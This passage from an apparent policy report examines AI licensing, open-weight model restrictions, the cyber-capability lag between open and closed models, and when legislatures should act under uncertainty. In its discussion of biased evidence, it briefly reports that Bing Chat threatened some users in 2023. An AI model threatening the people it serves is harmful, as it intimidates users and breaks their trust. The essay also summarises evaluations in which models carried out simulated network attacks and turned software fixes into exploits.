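Yet the June 12 letter did rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act. Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review so that officials could act quickly and secretly against foreign threats. A licensing law for AI with the same exemptions would permit the same conduct. So might a law with a vague standard, such as whether a company has "sufficiently mitigated" its risks, especially if judges defer to officials on national security or the evidence is secret.

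Informal approval was also faster than some statutory procedures would be. OpenAI waited twelve days for a broad launch and Anthropic waited nineteen for Fable's return, whereas each stage of review under the 2024 bill could have taken about 90 days. But both companies had the government's attention. Lutnick held regular calls with Anthropic during the dispute, and dozens of prominent security experts defended the company. A start-up with one model and no contacts in Washington would probably have waited longer, so a fixed deadline would help it more.

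The episode is therefore weak evidence against statutory licensing and stronger evidence against open-ended discretion. It does support one argument against any licensing law, that officials can badly misjudge a model even when better evidence is easy to get. Good procedure helps correct such mistakes sooner but does not prevent them.

### Safeguards each side would accept

The parties disagree more about the conditions under which the government could stop a dangerous model than about whether it should have that power. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models that third-party assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated its support for such a power on the day it lost Fable. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to act against a model,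 and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

| Question | Trump administration | Anthropic | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the government block a model? | Yes, through export controls, though the June order disclaims mandatory licensing | Yes, under a statute | Yes, temporarily and under a statute |
| Who assesses the risk? | Government evaluators, with company-hired auditors checking internal controls | Third parties, as well as government testers before release | Leaves this open |
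| Are the standards public? | No, the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished | Yes, in a transparent and clear process | Yes, with mandatory disclosure |
| Who can overrule a decision? | The June order creates no right to challenge one in court | Wants protection against arbitrary decisions but names no reviewing body | Courts, and potentially Congress |

The administration has moved least toward binding safeguards. In July, Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the export bureau's policies more closely instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler doubted that more regulation would improve national security. But Kessler expected the government to develop further rules on frontier releases, and the September accord left room for legislation.

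Secrecy is the hardest point to settle, because publishing a benchmark's exact hacking tasks would help developers train models to pass it and could help attackers. A law could keep the test questions secret while publishing the abilities they measure, the score that triggers a restriction, and the reasons for each decision with sensitive details removed. The company and a judge with security clearance could see the rest. Officials could still suspend a model immediately in an emergency, a power that some of the bills in Congress include. The suspension would expire within days unless they defended it before the judge.

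## Can open-weight restrictions be enforced, and how much time would they buy?

Even if an authority correctly judges a model too dangerous to release openly, a developer in another country may publish an equally capable one. Restricting open weights therefore mostly delays public access to dangerous abilities. Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in the meantime.

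### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag. They find an earlier closed model that scored about as well as a new open one and count the months between their releases.

The most detailed measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones concerns hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks. A data analyst could do the easiest, while the hardest required ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months.

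The institute also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. Together the two results give a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

That range describes only the best open model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier of cyber ability. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It is also unclear from these results whether a model that stalled partway through an attack lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. But the testers made no special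 effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Open models were also much cheaper. A full-length run in the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy 71 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. Extra runs help only if the weaker model fails by chance, not because it is incapable of some step.

Other groups get different figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks as of October 2026, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability, and later matched GLM-5.2 to a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model on cyber tasks. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

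| Measurement | Field | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
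| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | Leading open models | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | Leading open models | 8 to 10 months |

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks, but Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The measured gap seems to depend more on the choice of test than on the date. Developers can tune a model to public questions, intentionally or not, so the longer lag on private tests is probably a better guide to how a model will perform against an unfamiliar target.

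The next year should be more informative. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before those jumps, and warned that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which appeared in July, was "significantly below" the newest closed models. If no open model has matched Mythos Preview by January 2027, open models' lag in cyber ability will have grown to at least nine months.

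### Calculating the delay

Defenders get the lag between closed and open models whether or not a government restricts open weights. A restriction adds only the time by which it delays the first open model with a given ability.

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking ability in month 0. An American developer would publish an equivalent open model in month 6, a Chinese developer in month 7, and a developer in a third country in month 12.

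| Who restricts | First publication | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 6, American | None |
| United States only | Month 7, Chinese | 1 month |
| China only | Month 6, American | None |
| Both | Month 12, third country | 6 months |
| Both, but somebody leaks the American weights in month 9 | Month 9, leaked copy | 3 months |

The American rule alone would gain one month, the Chinese rule alone would gain none, and the two together would gain six, so each rule is much more useful if the other country also restricts. If American officials think China is 50% likely to adopt its rule, the expected gain from theirs is 3.5 months.

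The example overstates the American rule's effect by assuming that the American developer would publish first. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Eleven days before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Alibaba released an open model that scored higher on Epoch AI's general index, at 145.8 against 140.8. The margins of error overlap, and a general index may miss a particular danger, but blocking OpenAI's release would probably have gained no time.

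An American restriction would matter much more if a leading lab wanted to release the weights of a model close to its best closed one. Based on the measurements above, such a release would give the public that model's capabilities roughly four to eight months earlier than otherwise, and a restriction could preserve most of that delay. No leading closed lab has announced such a plan, so for now the restriction would be a precaution in case one changes its strategy.

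### Where a rule could act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The candidates are the developer, the site hosting the files, the cloud company running the model, the business using it, and the chip supply.

Open-weight restrictions are easiest to enforce against developers. Only a few companies can train a leading model, and officials know who they are. A company with staff, offices and investors also has a lot to lose by breaking the law. But a government can enforce its restrictions only against companies within its jurisdiction.

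The United States came close to controlling weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, so a company that needed a license to copy its weights to a data center abroad could have published them without one. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of letting developers publish without a license outweighed the risks at the time.

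The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so it left no evidence about enforcement. Extending it to open weights would have had little effect at that compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, three of the strongest open models of late 2025 and early 2026, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a twentieth of the threshold. The White House's 2026 voluntary framework also leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

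A hosting site such as Hugging Face could remove a model, which would stop casual users but not determined ones. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive and takes about six hours to download at one gigabit per second. A site would have to act within hours to prevent copies from spreading, and altered copies would be harder to recognize.

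Running such a model is harder than storing it. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and few criminals own that many. A cloud company could refuse to run certain models or check the identity of anyone renting that much hardware. But it would need a way to tell what its customers are running, and cloud companies in other countries might not cooperate. This control also weakens quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

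In July 2026 American officials floated limits on American companies' use of Chinese models. An essay in Just Security called one version "the puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports". Criminals would ignore such a rule, so it would prevent little misuse, though Chinese developers would lose customers. It could have an indirect effect if the lost income left them less to spend on training, but they could still sell to the rest of the world.

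Chip controls take effect earliest, because a developer who cannot train a strong model cannot publish one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits them with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. One workaround is remote access, in which Chinese companies use advanced chips without importing them. The Commerce Department tried to restrict it with an interim rule on November 16 (CNAS, *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*).

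Chip controls slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and they may have encouraged open release. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, says China makes up for scarce hardware by publishing its models and letting programmers around the world improve them.

Stopping distillation, as Anthropic has proposed, might also slow Chinese developers, but the Kimi K3 case doesn't show by how much. Moonshot, K3's developer, denied the accusation that it had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Just Security, thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to make a difference. It was released only five weeks before K3.

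No single measure would be enough. The strongest combination is probably a rule for developers, to prevent the first release, and identity checks at cloud companies, to limit who can run the largest models if their weights get out. Both measures work best in the first year, before smaller models catch up.

### China's turn toward control

Since Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, Chinese policy affects how much time restrictions would buy more than US policy does. The Chinese government has long had the power to stop a release. An August 2026 essay in Tech Policy Press inferred from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials had not considered any of them an unacceptable risk. Open release also serves Chinese industrial policy. It attracts outside programmers and can help Chinese chip makers compete with Nvidia, whose software ties many developers to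 its chips.

Chinese officials were already considering limits in July, when the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreigners' use of their strongest models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute that cites Reuters. One option was to ban public release altogether. On October 1, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted that the most powerful Chinese models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

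On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, also from October, CNAS interpreted the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its longtime support for open-weight models.

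China's draft export rules may not stop its companies from releasing open models. The draft excludes access through websites, apps and APIs (connections that let other software use a model), so foreigners could still use Chinese models as online services. It also excludes technology that is already public, and AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

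Beijing is therefore building a procedure that could let it refuse a release, though the companies in the first cases it has made public passed. The public consultation on the draft rules closed on November 15, with final rules to follow. A good test will be whether officials allow the release of an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. They would have a reason to refuse, because the draft's purposes include protecting critical infrastructure from autonomous malicious software.

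Chinese officials may also want to keep a technological advantage. That motive would make the restriction less dependable, because the government could release models again when openness suited it better. Closing the models also wouldn't satisfy everyone in Washington. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, worries most about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones, and considers it irrelevant whether they publish the weights.

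Some developers outside China are becoming more cautious too. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Meta concluded that one of its models "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". If Meta keeps its future frontier models closed, many of the national AI projects that adapt open models will need a different base. Several already use models from the French company Mistral. How much time a joint American and Chinese restriction would buy depends on third-country developers like Mistral.

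A joint restriction could start without a treaty. AsiaOne reports that the two countries set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September. They could use these to compare test results on a dangerous model before either let a company publish it. Each would have to trust that the other was not just using the delay to catch up.

### What defenders can do with the time

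AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Defenders can search their own software for flaws, fix them, and get the fixes to users. This time is much less useful if defenders cannot use those models. The American export order of June 2026 cut many of them off from Mythos and Fable for two to three weeks.

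Getting fixes to users may be the slowest step. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users in an update. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, so a defender who uses a closed model to find hundreds of flaws, then publishes the fixes but ships them slowly, could make users less safe for a while. Software makers can respond by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, and a few extra months are enough to make that change.

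Other organizations move more slowly. One critic of open release told The Next Web that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Suppose hospitals install updates every three months, on dates spread evenly over the year. A one-month delay would give a third of them time to install a fix they would otherwise have missed, and a delay of three months or more would give all of them time. The one-month delay from an American rule in the worked example would therefore not help most hospitals. Old medical devices that nobody updates would remain exposed however long the delay lasted.

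These figures apply only to cyber defense, and AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. For biological weapons, a delay of a few months would matter only if governments used it for something quick, such as requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. Developing and distributing a vaccine normally takes longer than any delay in the table. A government that wanted years of protection would need good security against leaks and an agreement covering every country with a capable developer.

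### Findings that would change the answer

The case for restriction would be much stronger if Beijing stopped a company from publishing a highly capable model, because the next open model would then have to come from a developer further behind. It would also be stronger if, by early 2027, open models still had not matched the closed models of April 2026, since a wide gap means few developers can supply a substitute. Records of how quickly organizations install fixes would show whether they had used the extra time.

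Restricting open weights would be futile if developers in several countries reached the same ability within weeks of one another, or if a model with that ability could run on a home computer. It would also do little to stop criminals who could get the same help through stolen or resold access to closed models, so a count of how many attackers use open models and how many use closed ones would be especially useful.

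A legislature could act before all these questions are answered. It could reverse the Diffusion Rule's exemption and restrict publication only when a model is clearly more dangerous than the best open model already available anywhere. This rule would not have restricted gpt-oss-120b unless tests had found an unusual danger in it, but it would apply if a leading lab decided to publish a model like Mythos Preview. Officials would have to test the best foreign open models regularly, which CAISI and AISI already do. They would also need to lift a restriction once an equivalent model appeared elsewhere, because keeping it would burden domestic developers and their users without gaining any more time.

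## Acting early or waiting for evidence

It may take another year or more to find out whether open-weight restrictions work, and much of the evidence on licensing and compute thresholds is also missing. A legislature can write rules now and probably get some of them wrong, or it can wait and risk the harm those rules would have prevented.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is young, governments can control it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

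Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* why the two conditions rarely occur together. Many effects appear only after people have built products on a technology and changed their habits around it, and by then companies and customers have an interest in keeping it. The open-weight dispute of July 2026, in which hundreds of signatories opposed a ban, fits this pattern.

Parson thinks the dilemma is real but not hopeless. Airlines and nuclear plants have good safety records even though nobody can calculate every way they might fail. A fairly small number of competent organizations run them and build precautions into equipment and training. Regulators struggle more when a technology is hard to define or when its risk depends on how people choose to use it, and Parson lists AI among the poorly defined technologies. A closed frontier model shares some of a nuclear plant's advantages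 because one company runs it, but an open-weight model does not.

Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, advice that Genus and Stirling say later writers have often neglected. It means keeping several options open, avoiding large fixed costs, and choosing projects whose mistakes people can discover and fix quickly. Collingridge also warned that competition between companies or countries makes correction harder, because competitors concentrate on winning with the current technology and stop exploring alternatives. The advice was about technologies such as power stations, but it applies equally well to laws. A legislature can ask how soon people would notice that an AI rule was wrong, how hard the rule would be to change, and how much damage it would do in the meantime.

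### The value of keeping an option open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced quasi-option value, the value of being able to use information that arrives later when a choice is irreversible. Suppose a company could build a resort in a wild valley and earn 10 in the first few years, after which the resort would either earn a further 40 or lose 50, with equal chances. Building now has an expected value of 10 + 20 − 25 = 5, so it looks better than never building. But if the company waits until it knows which outcome to expect, it gives up the early 10 and can build only in the good case, for an expected value of 20.

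In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show that a planner who ignores future information understates the case for leaving the valley alone. They also stress that an irreversible action can be right. If the early profit were 30 instead of 10, building now would be worth 25, more than waiting.

In AI policy, this argument gives reasons both to act early, because nobody can undo a pandemic, and to wait, because a rule can impose costs that nobody can recover. The OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of spending on equipment that has only one use, and a company's spending on license applications is similar. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, examined both effects together and found that they "work in opposite directions".

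In Pindyck's main example, a policy costing $2 billion would end a source of pollution and bring expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors it. But the government could wait ten years, learn whether each ton of pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and adopt the policy only if the damage is high. Waiting turns out to be $87 million better. Either of two changes reverses the result:

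| Change to the example | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $87 million |
| Pollution fades by 1 percent a year instead of 2 | Act now | $162 million |
| Repeal recovers 90 percent of the policy's cost | Act now | $98 million |

The change in the second row increases the total damage as well as making it last longer, so irreversibility does not account for the whole difference.

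The third row is the most useful for a legislature because it shows how much of the cost repeal must recover. If repeal recovered less than 62.5 percent, the government would keep the policy even after learning that the damage was low, so the power to repeal would be worth nothing. Under Pindyck's formula, acting early is better than waiting only if repeal recovers at least about three-quarters of the cost. A clause that lets Congress repeal an AI law therefore has little value if companies have already spent most of the money.

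Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty can favor waiting. If the possible damage is $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30, the average is the same, but the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. The pollution in his example builds up slowly, so a government that gets bad news after ten years can still prevent most of the damage. Disagreement among experts about AI is a weaker reason to wait if the first clear evidence that a model is dangerous is a catastrophe, because a government that waits for that evidence can't prevent the catastrophe.

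### A worked decision

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a disaster with 100 units of harm before good evidence arrives, and that rules adopted now would halve that chance. The early rules would then prevent 5 units of expected harm. But suppose the legislature also has a 60 percent chance of choosing a wrong rule, such as one that blocks many harmless models, and that this would cause 15 units of harm. The expected harm from error is 9 units, so waiting is better by 4 units.

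If the legislature can fix half of its wrong rules before they do any damage, the expected loss from error falls to 4.5, and acting early is better than waiting by 0.5.

More generally, acting early is better when

s × p × L > w × (1 − r) × c

where p is the chance of a disaster during the wait, L the loss, s the share of the risk that early rules remove, w the chance of a wrong rule, c its cost, and r the share of wrong rules that can be repaired. The next table changes only p. Positive numbers favor acting early.

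| Chance of disaster during the wait | No wrong rules repaired | Half repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −6.5 | −2 |
| 9% | −4.5 | 0 |
| 10% | −4 | +0.5 |
| 18% | 0 | +4.5 |
| 20% | +1 | +5.5 |

If wrong rules are never repaired, acting early makes sense only if the chance of disaster is above 18 percent, but if half of them are repaired, the threshold falls to 9 percent. Somebody who puts the chance at 12 percent should therefore oppose a rule that nobody can fix and support an otherwise identical rule that the legislature can fix half the time. Some disagreements that seem to be about how dangerous AI is may be about how well legislatures correct their mistakes.

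This result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. Repairs take time, and if each repaired rule causes a loss of 5 before the legislature fixes it, the expected loss from error rises from 4.5 to 6 and waiting is again the better choice. The length of the wait matters too. If the 10 percent risk is spread evenly over ten years and good evidence will arrive in two, only about 2 percent falls within the wait, and the early rules are worth 1. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that a later legislature will be just as able to act, which Collingridge doubted.

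### How much evidence to demand

The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". The 2025 edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting might make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI's abilities suddenly jumped. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. Entrenchment is a more serious worry than waste, because a useless rule does little harm if the legislature soon repeals it.

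Some participants in the debate want strong evidence before governments do anything new. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. Members of Congress who opposed California's S.B. 1047 objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass-casualty harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood the marginal risk of AI.

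Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They would require a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for lighter measures based on weaker evidence. The worked example supports this approach because the harder a rule is to repair, the greater the danger needed to justify it.

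Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Developers choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure, and there is no data on kinds of disaster that have never happened. Much AI research depends on money from companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues complain that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not list industry ties held by five of its seventeen authors. A later disclaimer acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not refute the argument that heavier commitments need better evidence. The bias also does not all run in one direction, since a developer may gain by making its models sound powerful.

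Bommasani and colleagues answer part of this criticism in the California report by broadening what counts as evidence to include simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with other industries. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. In 2025 they considered the evidence on scams and privacy violations well established, and the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control unclear but growing. Experts looking at the same facts estimated that the less certain harms were anywhere from months to decades away.

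Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such forecasts can guide policy at all. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, they argue that estimates of the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful because there is no past data to check them against. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever form it takes. In the worked example, if resilience cut the loss from 100 to 60, early rules would be worth 3 instead of 5, and waiting would be better even if the legislature could repair half its mistakes.

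Resilience is attractive because faster software updates and better disease surveillance would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless. But resilience takes time to build, especially against biological weapons. A legislator who rejects probabilities but accepts the other numbers and decides to wait is still acting as if the chance of disaster were below 9 or 18 percent. It is easier to judge whether the chance is above or below such a figure than to estimate it exactly.

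In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman suggest slowing the adoption of a new technology. They analyze an economy that can adopt it sector by sector while learning whether it is dangerous. The best path is usually to start slowly and speed up if no serious danger appears. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can justify slower adoption, because a mistake would do more harm. This is a good argument for caution about uses such as having AI run a power grid. It is less helpful against misuse, because criminals can adopt a model without permission, and a government cannot easily slow the use of weights that anyone can download.

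### Rules that produce evidence

Waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that people can get without taking the irreversible step and information that comes only from taking it. Biologists can study the plants in a valley without building on it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. The case for some action is stronger when only action will produce the information. How much action is justified depends on how soon further action stops producing new information, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

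Policymakers can get some evidence about AI before they act and some only by acting. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities before its release if the developer gives them access. But nobody can learn how an incident-reporting system works in practice without setting one up, so a government that waits for proof that it works may never get it.

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

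They list 15 goals for such rules. Among other things, developers would register frontier systems even if they never planned to release them, report on their own risk assessments and those of outsiders, document their computing resources, and report serious incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully met nine of the goals and the United States only one, by having a government AI institute. American states have since adopted several of the others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes where AI researchers around the world agree, called for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers.

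The worked example shows what such information could be worth. Suppose officials can't yet tell which of two cases lies behind the 10 percent chance of disaster. There is a 20 percent chance that the technology is very dangerous, in which case a disaster is 50 percent likely, and an 80 percent chance that it is safe. If developers' reports immediately showed which case was true, the legislature would adopt strict rules only in the dangerous case. The rules would then be worth 25 and have an expected cost of 9, even with no repairs, for a net gain of 16. Because the dangerous case has a 20 percent chance, the expected gain from the reports is 3.2. Waiting without reports gains nothing, and adopting strict rules without them loses 4, so the reporting rule is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.2.

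The reports must become clear quickly, however. If half the danger has passed before they do, strict rules are worth only 12.5 in the dangerous case, and the expected gain falls to 0.7. A yearly report might therefore be nearly useless in an industry that releases new models every few months.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models above a compute threshold "practically negligible", since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is roughly right for a simple registry, but less so for their full list of measures, which includes independent risk assessments. When critics object to the burden, they reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, but smaller companies may not have.

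Another objection is that disclosure leads to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded people. This answer is convincing for a registry that only collects facts. It is weaker if officials can also suspend a registration, as in Hadfield's proposal, because they can then stop a model without a new law.

Bad evidence is probably a bigger problem than too much paperwork. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may use the documents in court. They want to make documentation compulsory and let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. But the same fear of lawsuits would give developers a reason to write vague, reassuring reports. A rule that specifies the tests, the amount of computation to use and the format of the results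 would give developers less room to be vague than one that requires a description of the risks.

States can also produce evidence by trying different rules. CSIS describes them as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law. California only requires a developer to disclose whether it used an outside auditor, while Illinois requires an audit. If Illinois audits regularly uncover problems that companies missed, other legislatures will have a good reason to require audits too. The comparison will be imperfect because the same few companies operate in both states and may follow the stricter rule everywhere. A federal law that displaced state rules early would end the experiment, though it would also spare companies the cost of complying with several sets of rules.

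### What each rule reveals and how hard it is to undo

Licenses, compute thresholds and open-weight restrictions differ in how much they would teach a government and in how easily the government could retreat.

| Rule | What it reveals | What it can hide | What is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| License to release a model | Detailed test results for each covered model | How a refused model would have performed in use | The agency, and companies' spending on approval |
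| Compute threshold with reporting duties | Which large models exist, and whatever developers must report | Dangerous models below the line | A figure that several legislatures have copied |
| Open-weight restriction | Little, unless it requires tests | What outside researchers would have found | The loss of developers and businesses that moved elsewhere |

Licensing would produce the most detailed evidence, because developers would have to supply it to get approval. But it would also distort what officials learn from their mistakes, because the public will probably find out if an agency approves a dangerous model, while nobody sees the benefits lost when it refuses a harmless one. An agency that learns only from the first kind of error will tend to become stricter. It could correct for this by letting some borderline models operate with a limited number of users and monitoring the results.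 Outsiders could learn little from the informal federal approvals of 2026 because so much about them was secret.

Licensing would also be the hardest of these rules to abandon. Companies that had paid for approval would not want new competitors to avoid the expense, and the agency's staff would have jobs to defend. Justifying licensing therefore takes a greater danger, or better evidence, than justifying a rule that is easy to drop.

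A compute threshold with reporting duties would give officials shallower information about more companies. Changing the threshold is simple in principle but may be harder in the United States, where California, New York and Illinois share one figure. If one state changed its figure, developers would have to follow two definitions, so they would have a reason to lobby against the change. Letting an agency adjust the figure within limits would be safer than writing it permanently into a statute.

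Restricting open weights fits the economists' original argument best, because the weights can still be published later. But some information comes only from release. A staged release could serve the same purpose as the exploratory wells. If 50 research groups had the weights for three months, they would learn a lot about what the model could do without its safeguards, though not about how thousands of criminals would use it.

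Evidence-producing rules also carry a political risk, because a legislature may treat each report as a reason to ask for another. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco industry used calls for more research to delay regulation. The 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues proposed a partial answer, a blueprint that matches policy responses to different conditions. Casper and colleagues found it too vague to use, but a law could make it specific. For example, if two independent laboratories found that a model gives novices substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, the law could require the developer to withhold the weights while officials review the results. Legislators would then debate the standard before they knew which company it would affect, and a developer could not respond to a bad result by asking for another year of study.

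## What earlier regulatory regimes show about lock-in

Whether a legislature should risk an imperfect AI rule depends partly on how long the rule's mistakes would last. AI laws are too new to provide direct evidence, but the United States has regulated drugs, nuclear reactors, supercomputers and encryption long enough to show which rules officials managed to change.

### How a rule becomes fixed

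Companies that have paid to comply with a rule, and the officials who run it, have reasons to keep it. A company may even defend a rule it opposed before the law passed. Testing firms and specialist lawyers also come to depend on the rule and follow every proposed change, while the people a bad rule harms often don't know it exists.

A definition becomes harder to change once several states have copied it. If three states use the same figure and each independently has an even chance of correcting it in a given year, the chance that all three will correct it that year is one in eight.

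Legislatures also have little time, and correcting an outdated definition competes with budgets and emergencies for it. The definition can therefore stay in law for years even if nobody defends it.

The same forces also keep good rules in place. A company will invest more in safety if it expects a requirement to last, so durability is a problem only if the rule was wrong from the start or became so later.

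### When a legal proxy stops working

Many rules regulate something easy to measure in place of something hard to measure. Speed limits, for example, use speed as a proxy for safe driving. The proxy is imperfect, but drivers know what the rule requires. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on such a proxy and the proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose.

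A badly defined rule can cover too much. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition accidentally included ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a new one.

A misspecified rule can also cover too little. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties to the music industry. Congress expected digital tape to become the standard, and the law's definition left out music stored on computer hard drives. Less than six years later, a portable MP3 player called the Rio made the law obsolete. Record companies sued and lost, even though the court recognized that its decision would leave the law with little effect.

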